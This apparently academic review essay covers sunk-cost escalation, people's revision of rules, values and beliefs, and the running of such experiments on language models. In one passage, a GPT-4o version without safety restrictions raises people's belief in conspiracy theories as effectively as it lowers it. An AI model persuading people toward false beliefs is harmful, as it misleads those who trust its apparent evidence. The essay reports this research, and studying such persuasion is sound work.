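Rekar and Perat (2024), in *Effect of Cognitive Reflection on Escalation of Commitment*, discuss the idea that people honour sunk costs because they automatically apply a rule against waste when they ought to stop and think. If so, people inclined to stop and think should escalate less. In Białek and colleagues' experiment, neither scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test nor skill with numbers predicted how people divided the money, but so few people escalated that there was little variation to predict.

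The timing of reflection may matter more than a general inclination to reflect. In three experiments, Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) had people choose a course and then decide, after receiving new information, whether to continue. One experiment used a standard escalation task and two used a game based on poker. Some participants planned in advance to deliberate at the critical moment ("if this happens, I will think it through"), and they were less likely to stick to a failing course. This is some of the clearest evidence that reflection can make people less rigid. To show that it improves their judgment and doesn't just make them readier to quit, an experiment would also need to include courses worth continuing.

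Setting a limit in advance is riskier. Camerer and Weber describe experiments by Chip Heath in which people often refused to invest further once the total would exceed a natural budget, even when the next investment was worth making. A studio that vowed never to spend more than $200 million on a film would abandon the first film in the table and lose $200 million instead of $85 million. Like the sunk-cost effect, a limit on total spending counts money already gone, but it pushes people toward stopping rather than continuing. A better rule would specify in advance which prospects would justify stopping.

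Comparing alternatives should help too, because it draws attention to what else the money could be used for. Camerer and Weber suggest that biotechnology companies succeed in abandoning most of their projects because managers look at many at once, which makes it easier to write off any one of them. Staw's task also offers participants a better alternative, which may be one reason participants in both replications moved money towards the more successful division.

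Holding people accountable can make them more likely to persist with a failing project if their bosses look only at results. Suppose a manager privately realizes that her project is doomed. If she cancels it, her boss will conclude that she chose badly. If she continues, that judgment is delayed and she might get lucky. She could therefore keep spending the company's money without deceiving herself. Camerer and Weber expect less of this among people with secure jobs and in firms run by their owners. By the same reasoning, she would have less reason to gamble if her boss judged how she made the decision, given what she knew, and could tell careful thought from a well-written excuse.

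Someone who takes over a decision doesn't have to defend their own earlier choice, and some field evidence fits this. Camerer and Weber cite a study in which banks' tendency to write off bad loans was related to turnover among their managers. In another study they cite, entrepreneurs who founded their businesses invested more in them than those who bought theirs. But they point out that these people may simply have held different opinions about the loans and the businesses. A founder who is unusually optimistic, for example, has more reason both to start a company and to keep investing in it.

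Successors can also take on a predecessor's commitments. Białek and colleagues mention an experiment in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether changing who is responsible reduces escalation, and classifies its result as mixed.

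### From projects to values

These studies are far more about how people pursue a goal than about what they value. The company in Staw's experiment wanted to make money whichever division got the investment, and nobody asked the students whether making money was worthwhile. A project can be judged by whether it serves its goal, but a value is often the standard used to judge other things. No set of five-year figures could therefore show Ruth that loyalty was no longer worthwhile.

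Values can, however, cause people to persist. Someone who sits through a dull play because she hates waste is acting coherently, but if she thought about it, she might realize that leaving early wouldn't waste any more money. If she then left, it could look as if she cared less about waste, when she had only corrected a mistake about what avoiding it requires.

People may also lose a lot by acting on their values. Suppose Ruth lied to the police for Dan and lost another friend over it. If she now decided that honesty mattered more, she would have to accept that she had lost that friend for nothing. Camerer and Weber note that escalation can follow a verbal commitment as well as spending, so defending Dan in public might have a similar effect. These are analogies, and the replications give little reason to expect that feeling responsible for a past choice would by itself make her much more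 stubborn.

Reflection could also make values rigid more directly, if the mental effort of working out a position acts as a sunk cost. Ruth would then cling to her view of loyalty because she had thought so hard about it. An early experiment suggested that people stick with choices that took them more mental work. But Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognition* that a series of direct replications failed, and that researchers still disagree about whether mental effort produces sunk-cost effects.

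## Experiments in which people face a contradiction or a contrary argument

Researchers have shown people contradictions in their choices between gambles, their values or their moral principles, or have given them arguments and evidence against what they believe. These experiments come closest to testing whether someone like Ruth would reconsider when presented with an awkward case. Staw's students saw that an investment was failing, but nobody showed them a contradiction in their own thinking.

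### Breaking a rule one has accepted

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to make two choices between gambles. In a standard version of the problem, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, which pay as follows:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
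| First choice, option B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, option C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, option D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A, because it is certain to make them rich, and D, because it offers a much larger prize for a slightly smaller chance of winning. Savage's theory of rational choice includes the sure-thing principle, which says that an outcome you will get either way should not affect your choice. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical, so under this principle someone who picks A should also pick C. At lunch, Savage gave answers that broke the principle. He later thought again, changed one of them and concluded that he had corrected an error. Allais thought that the original answers were reasonable.

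In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people would react as Savage did. They showed 110 participants, mostly students, six rules of rational choice. One rule, transitivity, requires a person who prefers A to B and B to C to choose A over C. Participants could let each rule choose for them or choose for themselves, and either choice could determine their payment. About 85 percent accepted each rule. Only about 11 percent accepted reversed versions, such as choosing C over A in the same case, so people weren't agreeing to everything.

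The researchers then had participants choose between gambles, selecting ones where people often break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. The researchers showed participants each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Number of violations | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
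|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases, participants changed both, or changed their choices but still broke the rule. The percentages are shares of violations, so a person who broke rules often counts several times.)

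Under the rule on irrelevant alternatives, if you choose A from A, B and C, you should still choose A when C is unavailable. Independence, which is closely related to Savage's principle, requires that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it after the same third gamble is mixed into both.

When people resolved a conflict, they usually kept the rule and changed the choice. By Converse's definition, the rules were more central than the choices. Yet people left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that some participants were tired. In a version where turning down a rule cost a dollar, participants left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last.

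### Why an earlier experiment found the opposite

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 people make choices with imaginary prizes, like those Allais gave Savage. Participants who broke Savage's principle then read an argument for it, while those who followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Few changed their choices.

Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed with an argument that someone else had written about one problem. In the newer experiment, participants contradicted a general rule they had accepted themselves and, as Nielsen and Rehbeck put it, could effectively give themselves advice. But nobody gave them a reason to break the rule.

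The results also differ less than they seem, because the figure of 47 percent combines six rules. For independence, the rule most like Savage's, participants changed their choices in only about a third of cases. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only rules for which they found good evidence that people saw violations as mistakes. Their own experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, with smaller effects. They suspect people have trouble recognizing when they have broken the more complicated rules.

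Bayle and colleagues also point to a recent replication of Slovic and Tversky's experiment, in which violations again persisted. Its 147 participants chose for real money. Before reading the arguments, 87 followed Savage's principle, and afterwards 86 did. The total barely changed because 32 people switched to following the principle while 33 switched to breaking it. Some people would probably have switched without reading anything. However, 31 of the 33 who abandoned the principle adopted the exact pattern that Allais had defended, which is hard to attribute to chance.

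People may have a reason to break even a rule that looks undeniable. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, give this example:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20 percent chance of paying €30, but gamble 1 has a 42 percent chance of paying €9 and gamble 2 only 38 percent. Gamble 1 is better by the rule that you should prefer higher chances of higher prizes. But if the last column comes up, anyone who chose gamble 1 gets nothing and knows they could have had €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret might understand the rule and still reject it. In an earlier experiment with payoffs a third as large, 42 percent of participants chose gamble 2.

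Herweg and colleagues used gambles like this one but left out the reversed rules, which might have made the normal ones look more attractive. They also let people revise all their answers, whether or not they conflicted. In about a quarter of cases, people broke a rule in a clearly interpretable way. Nearly 70 percent of those violations were intentional, in that people kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it. The rest were mistakes that people corrected. These proportions depend on the problems, which the researchers chose partly because regret might matter in them.

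A simpler approach is to show people their own earlier choices without mentioning any rule. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) did this in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* to separate preferences from mistakes, using choices about retirement savings that people had made under different descriptions of the same problem. Herweg and colleagues cite related results in which people who saw two such descriptions together tended to revise their choices to follow the independence rule.

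In an online version of their experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck also measured how reflective participants were, using ten puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test. When low scorers broke the independence rule, they changed their choices 36 percent of the time and dropped the rule 17 percent of the time. High scorers changed their choices less often (27 percent) and dropped the rule more often (30 percent). People who changed their choices took 28 seconds on average, while those who dropped the rule took 41. Some of the coherence in these experiments may therefore come from people quickly deferring to a rule, while some of those who thought longer decided that the rule was wrong or were confused by it.

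### Confronting people with their own values

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Milton Rokeach tried something similar with values. Students at Michigan State University ranked 18 values, including freedom and equality. The researchers then showed some of them that earlier students had, on average, ranked freedom first and equality eleventh, and commented that students apparently cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. They also showed them that supporters of civil rights demonstrations tended to rank equality higher. These students then compared the results with their own rankings and said how satisfied they were with what they had found. A control group only ranked the values.

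Rokeach reported in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973) that students who went through this self-confrontation ranked equality and freedom higher afterward, and that the change was still visible 15 to 17 months later. They were also more likely than the control group to respond to a letter inviting them to join the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organization. The letter did not mention the experiment, so they were probably not responding to please the researchers.

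Ranking freedom above equality is not a logical contradiction. Rokeach thought students changed because the ranking conflicted with their idea of themselves as fair people, which made them dissatisfied with themselves. If so, a student who was proud of putting freedom first would have had no reason to change. The researchers' comment also suggested which value students should move. They could instead have told students that equality sometimes requires limits on freedom, and nobody knows how many students would then have changed their rankings in the opposite direction.

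In 1979, Sandra Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Joel Grube tested the method with a half-hour television programme (*The Great American Values Test*, 1984). The programme encouraged viewers to think about freedom, equality and the beauty of nature. Stations in one part of Washington state broadcast it, while viewers in a comparison city could not see it. Weeks later, people who had watched without interruption gave more money to organizations that supported those values. But viewers chose whether to watch and whether to keep watching, and those who did may have been more generous anyway.

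Grube, Daniel Mayton and Ball-Rokeach reviewed this research in *Inducing Change in Values, Attitudes, and Behaviors* (1994) and concluded that self-confrontation can produce lasting changes. Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv used a different method in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (2014). They had students do exercises that included persuading themselves that helping people is important. The students came to value benevolence more, and the change lasted at least four weeks, which is long for a laboratory experiment but short compared with the panel studies.

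In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009), Gregory Maio, Ali Pakizeh and colleagues used self-confrontation to test whether a person's values form a system. When people came to rate one group of values as more important, they also raised their ratings of compatible values and lowered their ratings of those on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle. Their ratings of unrelated values stayed the same. This is some of the best evidence that revising a value can preserve coherence, because the other values adjust to it. Coppock and Green looked for a similar spread between policy opinions and did not find it.

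### Counterexamples, reasons and ethics classes

Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel, in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), found that people became less confident in a moral principle after considering a case where following it seems wrong. The principle was that in matters of life and death, one should always do whatever saves the most lives. The case was like that of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person and using the organs, which almost everyone thinks would be wrong. People were still less confident in the principle several hours later.

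Matthew Stanley and colleagues (2018) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*. Participants chose between two actions in a moral dilemma, read reasons supporting their choice, opposing it, or both, and then chose again. Those who read only opposing reasons were slightly more likely to switch than those who read only supporting ones, but most people kept their first choice whatever they read. Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice as better than the reasons against it.

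Stanley and colleagues recorded only which option people chose, so they could have missed losses of confidence too small to reverse a decision. The dilemmas also had reasonable arguments on both sides, and someone who has already thought of the opposing reasons has no need to change their mind when they read them. A counterexample is harder to dismiss because it relies on the person's own judgment about the case. Ruth can call an argument against her rule about loyalty weak, but if she agrees that the rule would require her to let an innocent person go to prison, and she thinks that would be wrong, she has to change either the rule or that judgment.

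But someone who revises a principle after reading one case might revise it again after the next. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were biased by the order of cases, accepting or rejecting principles partly according to which case they had read first. People who read about the surgeon and then doubted the principle of saving the most lives may have corrected an overconfident belief, or may just have been thinking about the surgeon. Researchers could tell the difference by giving people cases on both sides, in different orders, and checking whether they reach the same view.

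Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether moral arguments affect behaviour in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,143 university students to a class on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article by a philosopher, could watch a related video, and held a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then looked at what 495 of the students bought at campus restaurants.

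| | Class on meat | Class on charity |
|---|---|---|
| Thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, after the class | 43% | 29% |
| Purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat, before | 52% | 52% |
| The same, after | 45% | 52% |

This evidence is unusually strong because it comes from receipts rather than from students' reports of their own behaviour. The effect was modest, but it appeared again in a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), in which meat fell from 51 to 42 percent of the larger purchases. The comparison students in that study were not randomly assigned.

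It is unclear which part of the class mattered. Students may have accepted a moral argument, learned something about factory farms, or noticed that their classmates disapproved. In the second study, half the students also watched a film with footage of farms, but it made no detectable difference to their opinions. In Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, by contrast, the ethicists held stricter views but ate only slightly less meat. Perhaps an argument has its greatest effect on behaviour soon after someone hears it, before they have had years to get used to the conflict.

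### Evidence against what one believes

In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty summaries of two invented studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it didn't. Both sides thought the study supporting their own view was better, a tendency psychologists call biased assimilation. Both also said they now held their views more strongly. The experiment became a standard example of how evidence can make opposing views more extreme.

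But Lord, Ross and Lepper asked people how they thought their attitudes had changed, instead of measuring the attitudes again. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Greitemeyer (2014) asked about perceived change and also measured attitudes a second time. He first asked 662 Austrian students how violent video games affect aggression, on a scale from −5 (strongly decrease) to 5 (strongly increase). The students then read about two invented studies with opposite conclusions.

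| | Believed games increase aggression | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found an effect (1–7) | 4.71 | 3.36 |
| Quality of the study that found none (1–7) | 3.21 | 4.15 |
| Change they reported (above 0 means more convinced of the effect) | +0.12 | −0.20 |
| Belief before | 2.42 | −0.97 |
| Belief after | 2.02 | −0.65 |

Both groups judged the studies in their own favour and said they had moved further apart, but the gap between them shrank from 3.4 points to 2.7. Some of this narrowing may be the drift towards neutral that noisy answers produce, and the experiment had no comparison group that read nothing. But noise would not explain why people reported the opposite of what happened.

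Some of the sceptics were right to move towards the middle, because 123 of the 265 had said that violent games make people less aggressive, which neither study supported. It can also be reasonable to trust a study more when it agrees with what one already believes, as the objection to the motivated numeracy experiments (the $900 grocery receipt) showed.

Later researchers have seldom found backlash, in which contrary information makes people more extreme. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested factual corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and none of the corrections made people believe the false claim more. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Brendan Nyhan, Porter and colleagues corrected claims that Donald Trump had made in 2016. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him no less. They may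 have been protecting their attitude, or their support may never have depended on those claims.

Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, tried to provoke a backlash against opposing policy views. Over twelve days, they paid liberals to read articles on sites such as Breitbart and conservatives to read articles on sites such as Mother Jones. The 639 readers read an article every other day and wrote a short reaction to it, while another 319 people served as a control group. The readers' views on the economy, climate change, guns, immigration and Trump did not become more extreme, even among people with strong political identities. On some issues, readers became slightly more hostile to people who disagreed with them, but these differences were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of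 comparisons.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Casas and colleagues cite one by Christopher Bail and colleagues in which conservatives, but not liberals, became more extreme after a month of following an automated Twitter account that shared 24 messages a day from the other side. Ro'ee Levy found that subscribing to opposing news outlets on Facebook reduced hostility and left policy views unchanged. The lack of backlash among people who read the six partisan articles doesn't mean they were open-minded, since most of them weren't persuaded either. But the articles may not have contained a good reason to change.

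### Deliberating with other people

Disagreement in person can feel like a threat. Itzchakov and DeMarree (2022), in *Attitudes in an interpersonal context*, review experiments in which people faced disagreement about an opinion that was important or that they had already committed to. They defended the opinion and became more extreme. People who had not committed to an opinion and didn't know what the other person thought considered the issue in more complex ways.

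The listener's behaviour also affects the speaker's attitudes. In several experiments, people talked about an opinion to someone who either listened attentively and without judging them or listened less well. Those with good listeners became less defensive, saw more good and bad on both sides, and held less extreme views, although nobody had argued with them. They also felt less torn than people normally do when they see both sides. Their attitudes had become less coherent in the sense of being more mixed, but they seemed more open to changing them. Tesser's students, who thought alone, tended to move towards more extreme views.

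Deliberative polls combine these conditions on a larger scale. In the 2019 poll America in One Room, a nationally representative sample of more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend in Texas. They read balanced briefing materials, discussed five policy areas in small moderated groups, and questioned experts and politicians. A control group answered the same surveys but stayed at home.

James Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues reported in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most. For example, Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying for legal residence fell from about 80 to 40 percent. Democrats became less keen on some expensive programmes, such as giving every newborn child a government bond. A follow-up,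 *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), found that a year later the participants were more politically engaged and voted differently from the control group.

These are policy attitudes, which depend on both facts and values. A Republican who learns how long immigrants have lived in the country, or who meets one, may change position without caring less about the law. The design can't separate the effects of the briefing, the experts and the other participants. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may also be unusually willing to listen.

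Whether deliberation makes people's opinions more coherent is uncertain. *A Different Take on the Deliberative Poll* (Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Nick Allum, 2005) examined five British deliberative polls and found that constraint, the degree to which a person's opinions on some issues predict their opinions on others, increased on some subjects but not consistently. If people learn that a policy has costs they hadn't considered, they may stop agreeing with their side on every issue, which would lower constraint even as their reasoning improved.

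### Arguing with a language model about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are beliefs about facts, but many people hold them as firmly as values. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023, then tried to talk them out of the belief in three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked with the model about something else.

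Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. It fell even among people who said the theory was important to how they saw themselves. Participants also became less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories. A professional fact-checker judged 99 percent of a sample of the model's claims to be true.

Follow-up experiments suggest that people changed their minds mainly because of the evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello and colleagues varied the model's instructions, and the conversations no longer reduced conspiracy beliefs when the model could not use facts. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human* (2025), Esther Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to a human expert. This made little difference, so people do not seem to have changed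 their minds just because they trust machines or find it less embarrassing to back down in front of one.

If that is open-mindedness, people should also resist bad arguments. Costello, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026). They had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, a later model, which argued either for or against it. A version without safety restrictions raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. Instructions to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, and a second, corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

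People were therefore responding to what looked like evidence, and had little chance to check it during the conversation. Their willingness to revise could make their beliefs more or less accurate, depending on whether the model was right. The 2024 participants already believed their theories, while the 2026 participants were undecided and probably easier to move in either direction, so the results are not directly comparable.

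### When people revise

People seem more likely to revise when a challenge concerns something specific that they have said or done. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people their own rule beside their own choices, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to the evidence that each believer had given. Participants in Casas and colleagues' study read whatever the other side published, and their views did not change. But these experiments also differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would give everyone the same argument and relate it to only some people's own statements.

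It also helps if someone else points out the conflict. Participants who broke a rule they had accepted minutes earlier mostly needed to see the rule and their violation of it side by side. In Coppock and Green's study, supporters of small government changed their spending preferences after a researcher pointed out the mismatch. People thinking alone tend to produce more reasons of the kind they already have. But whoever points out a conflict can also influence how people resolve it, as Rokeach's comment about freedom did.

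The evidence on whether personal stakes make people more defensive is less consistent. People have little at stake when they change a choice between small gambles, and Itzchakov and DeMarree's review suggests that people defend opinions more when those opinions matter to them. Students in the meat ethics class changed their opinions more readily than they changed what they ate for lunch. Yet many people became less confident in conspiracy theories that mattered to them, and Rokeach's students apparently revised values they cared about. High stakes may make people defensive mainly when they feel attacked or would lose friends by changing their minds. None of these experiments varied the stakes while keeping the argument the same.

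## The same tests run on language models

In the experiments on conspiracy theories, a language model argued with people and people changed their minds. Other researchers have used language models as the participants, having them write one-sided essays, divide money between a company's divisions and reconsider their own answers. Some of the results look very similar to those from human participants.

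### Three explanations for a human-like result

A language model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers learned during training on vast amounts of text, most of it written by people. The context is the text the model is working from, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and any saved notes. A human-like result could therefore arise in three ways.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
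|---|---|
| The model imitates human writing, including accounts of the experiment itself | The effect grows when the prompt names the experiment and shrinks when the materials are unfamiliar |
| The model continues consistently with what is already in its context | The effect appears whoever wrote the earlier text, and disappears when researchers delete it |
| The experience has changed the model | The effect survives in a new conversation |

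The first two can work together. A model may have learned from human writing that people stick to what they have said, and so may give answers that fit the conversation so far. A lasting change is easier to rule out, because ordinary use doesn't alter a model's weights. Unless someone trains the model further or gives it notes from earlier conversations, every new conversation starts from the same point.

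### An essay about Vladimir Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran et al., 2025) reports a version of the induced-compliance experiment on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that is now several generations old. In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. The researchers told it that it could choose freely between a favourable and a hostile essay, but that one kind would be more useful. They then announced an unrelated task, told the model not to base its answers on the essay, and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, including one for how good a leader he was.

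The ratings still shifted in the direction of the essays. A favourable essay raised them by 2.2 standard deviations compared with the neutral essay, and a hostile one lowered them by 1.8. The second study, with 900 essays, tested whether the apparent choice mattered. Half the prompts offered a choice and half told the model what to write. The table gives average ratings in standardized units, where zero is the average for the whole study.

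| Essay | Told what to write | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| About the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The shift, measured from the neutral essay, was about a third larger in both directions when the model was given a choice. Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays' quality, and differences in quality did not explain the larger shift.

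When the model was given a choice, its ratings after favourable and hostile essays were 4.2 standard deviations apart, whereas arguing for an unpopular policy moved the students in the human replication by 0.26. These figures aren't comparable, because the standard deviation in an experiment on people mostly reflects how much they disagree with one another. Running one model 150 times is more like asking one person the same question 150 times, so the answers vary little and the same shift in points equals more standard deviations. A half-point shift is two standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.25 points, but only a third of one if it is 1.5.

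Lehr and colleagues treat the effect of choice as the most remarkable result, because theories of dissonance tie it to a sense of self. The replication in 39 laboratories failed to find this effect of choice in humans. GPT-4o behaved more like the participants described in decades of psychology papers than like the students in that replication, which is some evidence of imitation. The offer of a choice also used wording typical of dissonance experiments, so the model could have learned the pattern from descriptions of them.

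Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times and supplied the essay themselves in some conversations. In every version, ratings of Putin moved towards the essay, whether the model or the user had written it. One version presented the entire exchange as a single block of text, with labels showing who had written each part. Someone who reads another person's essay hasn't acted against their own opinion, so continuation can explain the shift but dissonance can't.

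Cummins and colleagues did not vary whether the model was offered a choice, so they did not explain why offering one made the effect larger. They point out that small, arbitrary changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also offer new data that they say invalidate the criticism.

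In the original studies, the essay was still in the context when the model rated Putin, so the studies provide no evidence that writing it changed the model.

### When the prompt names the experiment

Researchers can test for imitation by varying how easily a model could recognize the experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran several famous experiments with and without their names in the prompt, using either the textbook materials or invented ones. One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a person judges the lengths of lines after several others have given the same wrong answer. In Bose's version, scripted participants gave the wrong answers. The table shows how often gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, agreed with them.

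| Materials | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Lines, as in the original | 0% | 83% |
| Invented strings of symbols | 0% | 39% |

When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it stated the correct answer and then gave the majority's answer instead. Two of Meta's Llama models almost never conformed under either prompt. But the larger one conformed 46 percent of the time with lines and 4 percent with symbols when Bose named the experiment and also told it to play a warm, cooperative character. The gap suggests that the model was drawing on accounts of that experiment. Bose cautions that the name may instead work as an instruction, since it hints at what a participant should do. Under either interpretation, the models had no general tendency to follow a mistaken majority on an easy question.

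The same design could test the Putin result by mentioning dissonance in some prompts and replacing Putin with an invented leader in others. The invented leader would create a new problem, though, because the essay would be the model's only information about him. Bose had this problem with anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary number to influence an estimate. The number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers about real facts, but almost entirely determined its estimates of invented quantities. Relying on the number may have been reasonable there, since the model had no other information.

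### Programming dissonance into an agent

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) wrote three theories as decision rules and gave each to simulated people run by Gemma 2, a small Google model from 2024. They did not test whether a model already shows dissonance.

An agent with the dissonance rule listed its current attitudes and beliefs, looked for conflicts, and thought of three ways to resolve any serious one. It saved the most plausible resolution to memory. The second rule came from Elliot Aronson's self-consistency theory, in which conflicts matter only if they threaten a person's view of themselves as moral and competent. Agents with the third rule, based on Bem's self-perception theory, asked what kind of person they were, what kind of situation they were in, and what such a person would do. A fourth kind of agent had memories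 and a personality but none of these rules.

The agents took part in three simulated experiments. In the first, they repeated Brehm's experiment with consumer products. In the second, they turned pegs on a board, then agreed, for either $5 or $200, to tell the next participant that this dull task was enjoyable. In the third, they waited ten minutes, thinking they would have to eat a dead worm, then learned that they could measure it instead. The table compares the original results with those of 50 simulated people per condition.

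| | Original study | Dissonance | Self-consistency | Self-perception | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in rating of the chosen product, hard choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| The same, easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| Enjoyment of the dull task (−5 to 5), small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| The same, large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
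| The same, not paid or asked to praise it | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ate the worm after expecting to have to | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |

All three rules reproduced the main human patterns. Agents without a rule barely changed their ratings of the products and never ate the worm. Matyas and colleagues report that these agents showed no attitude change in any experiment. Yet they rated the dull task higher when they had agreed to praise it than when they had only agreed to describe it, whatever the payment. Continuation would predict this, and it resembles what happened to the students who argued for an unpopular policy. (The payment itself could also be responsible, because the comparison group received nothing.)

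A simulation like this can't show that language models have dissonance, because the researchers built dissonance into it. The prompt for the dissonance rule stated that people usually rationalize what they have done instead of reversing it. One simulated woman, Priya, then resolved her conflict by deciding that $5 was a reasonable payment for a quick favour.

Matyas and colleagues also adjusted the experiments by hand until the effects appeared. At first, agents often chose cheap items such as a wooden spoon over electronics because they objected to surveillance or consumerism. Some treated turning pegs as meditation, and some complained that the worm experiment was unethical. The researchers added memories that the pegs were tedious and that the agent had no ethical concerns about the product study. They say the result shows that the rules are sufficient to produce the patterns, and they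 attribute the shifts to the rules rather than to Gemma 2. Because three different rules worked, the simulation can't establish which theory is right about people.

### Failing investments and dead ends

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's investment task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The human figures in the table come from the replication by Dhanda and colleagues. Each figure is the amount, out of $20 million, given to the division that had received the first investment.

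| | o4-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the division, which did well | $14.4 million | $11.5 million |
| Inherited the choice, division did well | $14.2 million | $9.0 million |
| Chose the division, which did badly | $4.7 million | $8.4 million |
| Inherited the choice, division did badly | $5.2 million | $7.0 million |

The model moved money away from failing divisions more decisively than people did, and was slightly more decisive when it had made the first choice itself. Bose likewise found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, whether or not the prompt named the experiment, and notes that Pagliaro's earlier study of eight models found weak or negligible effects.

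Barkett and colleagues did produce escalation by changing the setting. When two copies of o4-mini discussed the investment as equals, they escalated in 99 percent of trials, compared with 46 percent when one decided and the other only advised. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. The executive was getting divorced, had a child's college fees to pay, and held stock options tied to the division. On average, o4-mini gave the division 69 percent of a $50 million budget.

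The executive's story makes its ending easy to predict, so imitation is the natural explanation, though the stock options also gave the character a selfish reason to continue. In the pairs, the models seem more likely to have been continuing the pattern of the conversation, since each message in favour of a plan makes another such message fit better. As an adviser, o4-mini supported moving money out of a successful division 86 percent of the time but out of a failing one only 13 percent of the time. This is the opposite of what it did as an investor, and it is hard to see how both results could reflect sound judgment.

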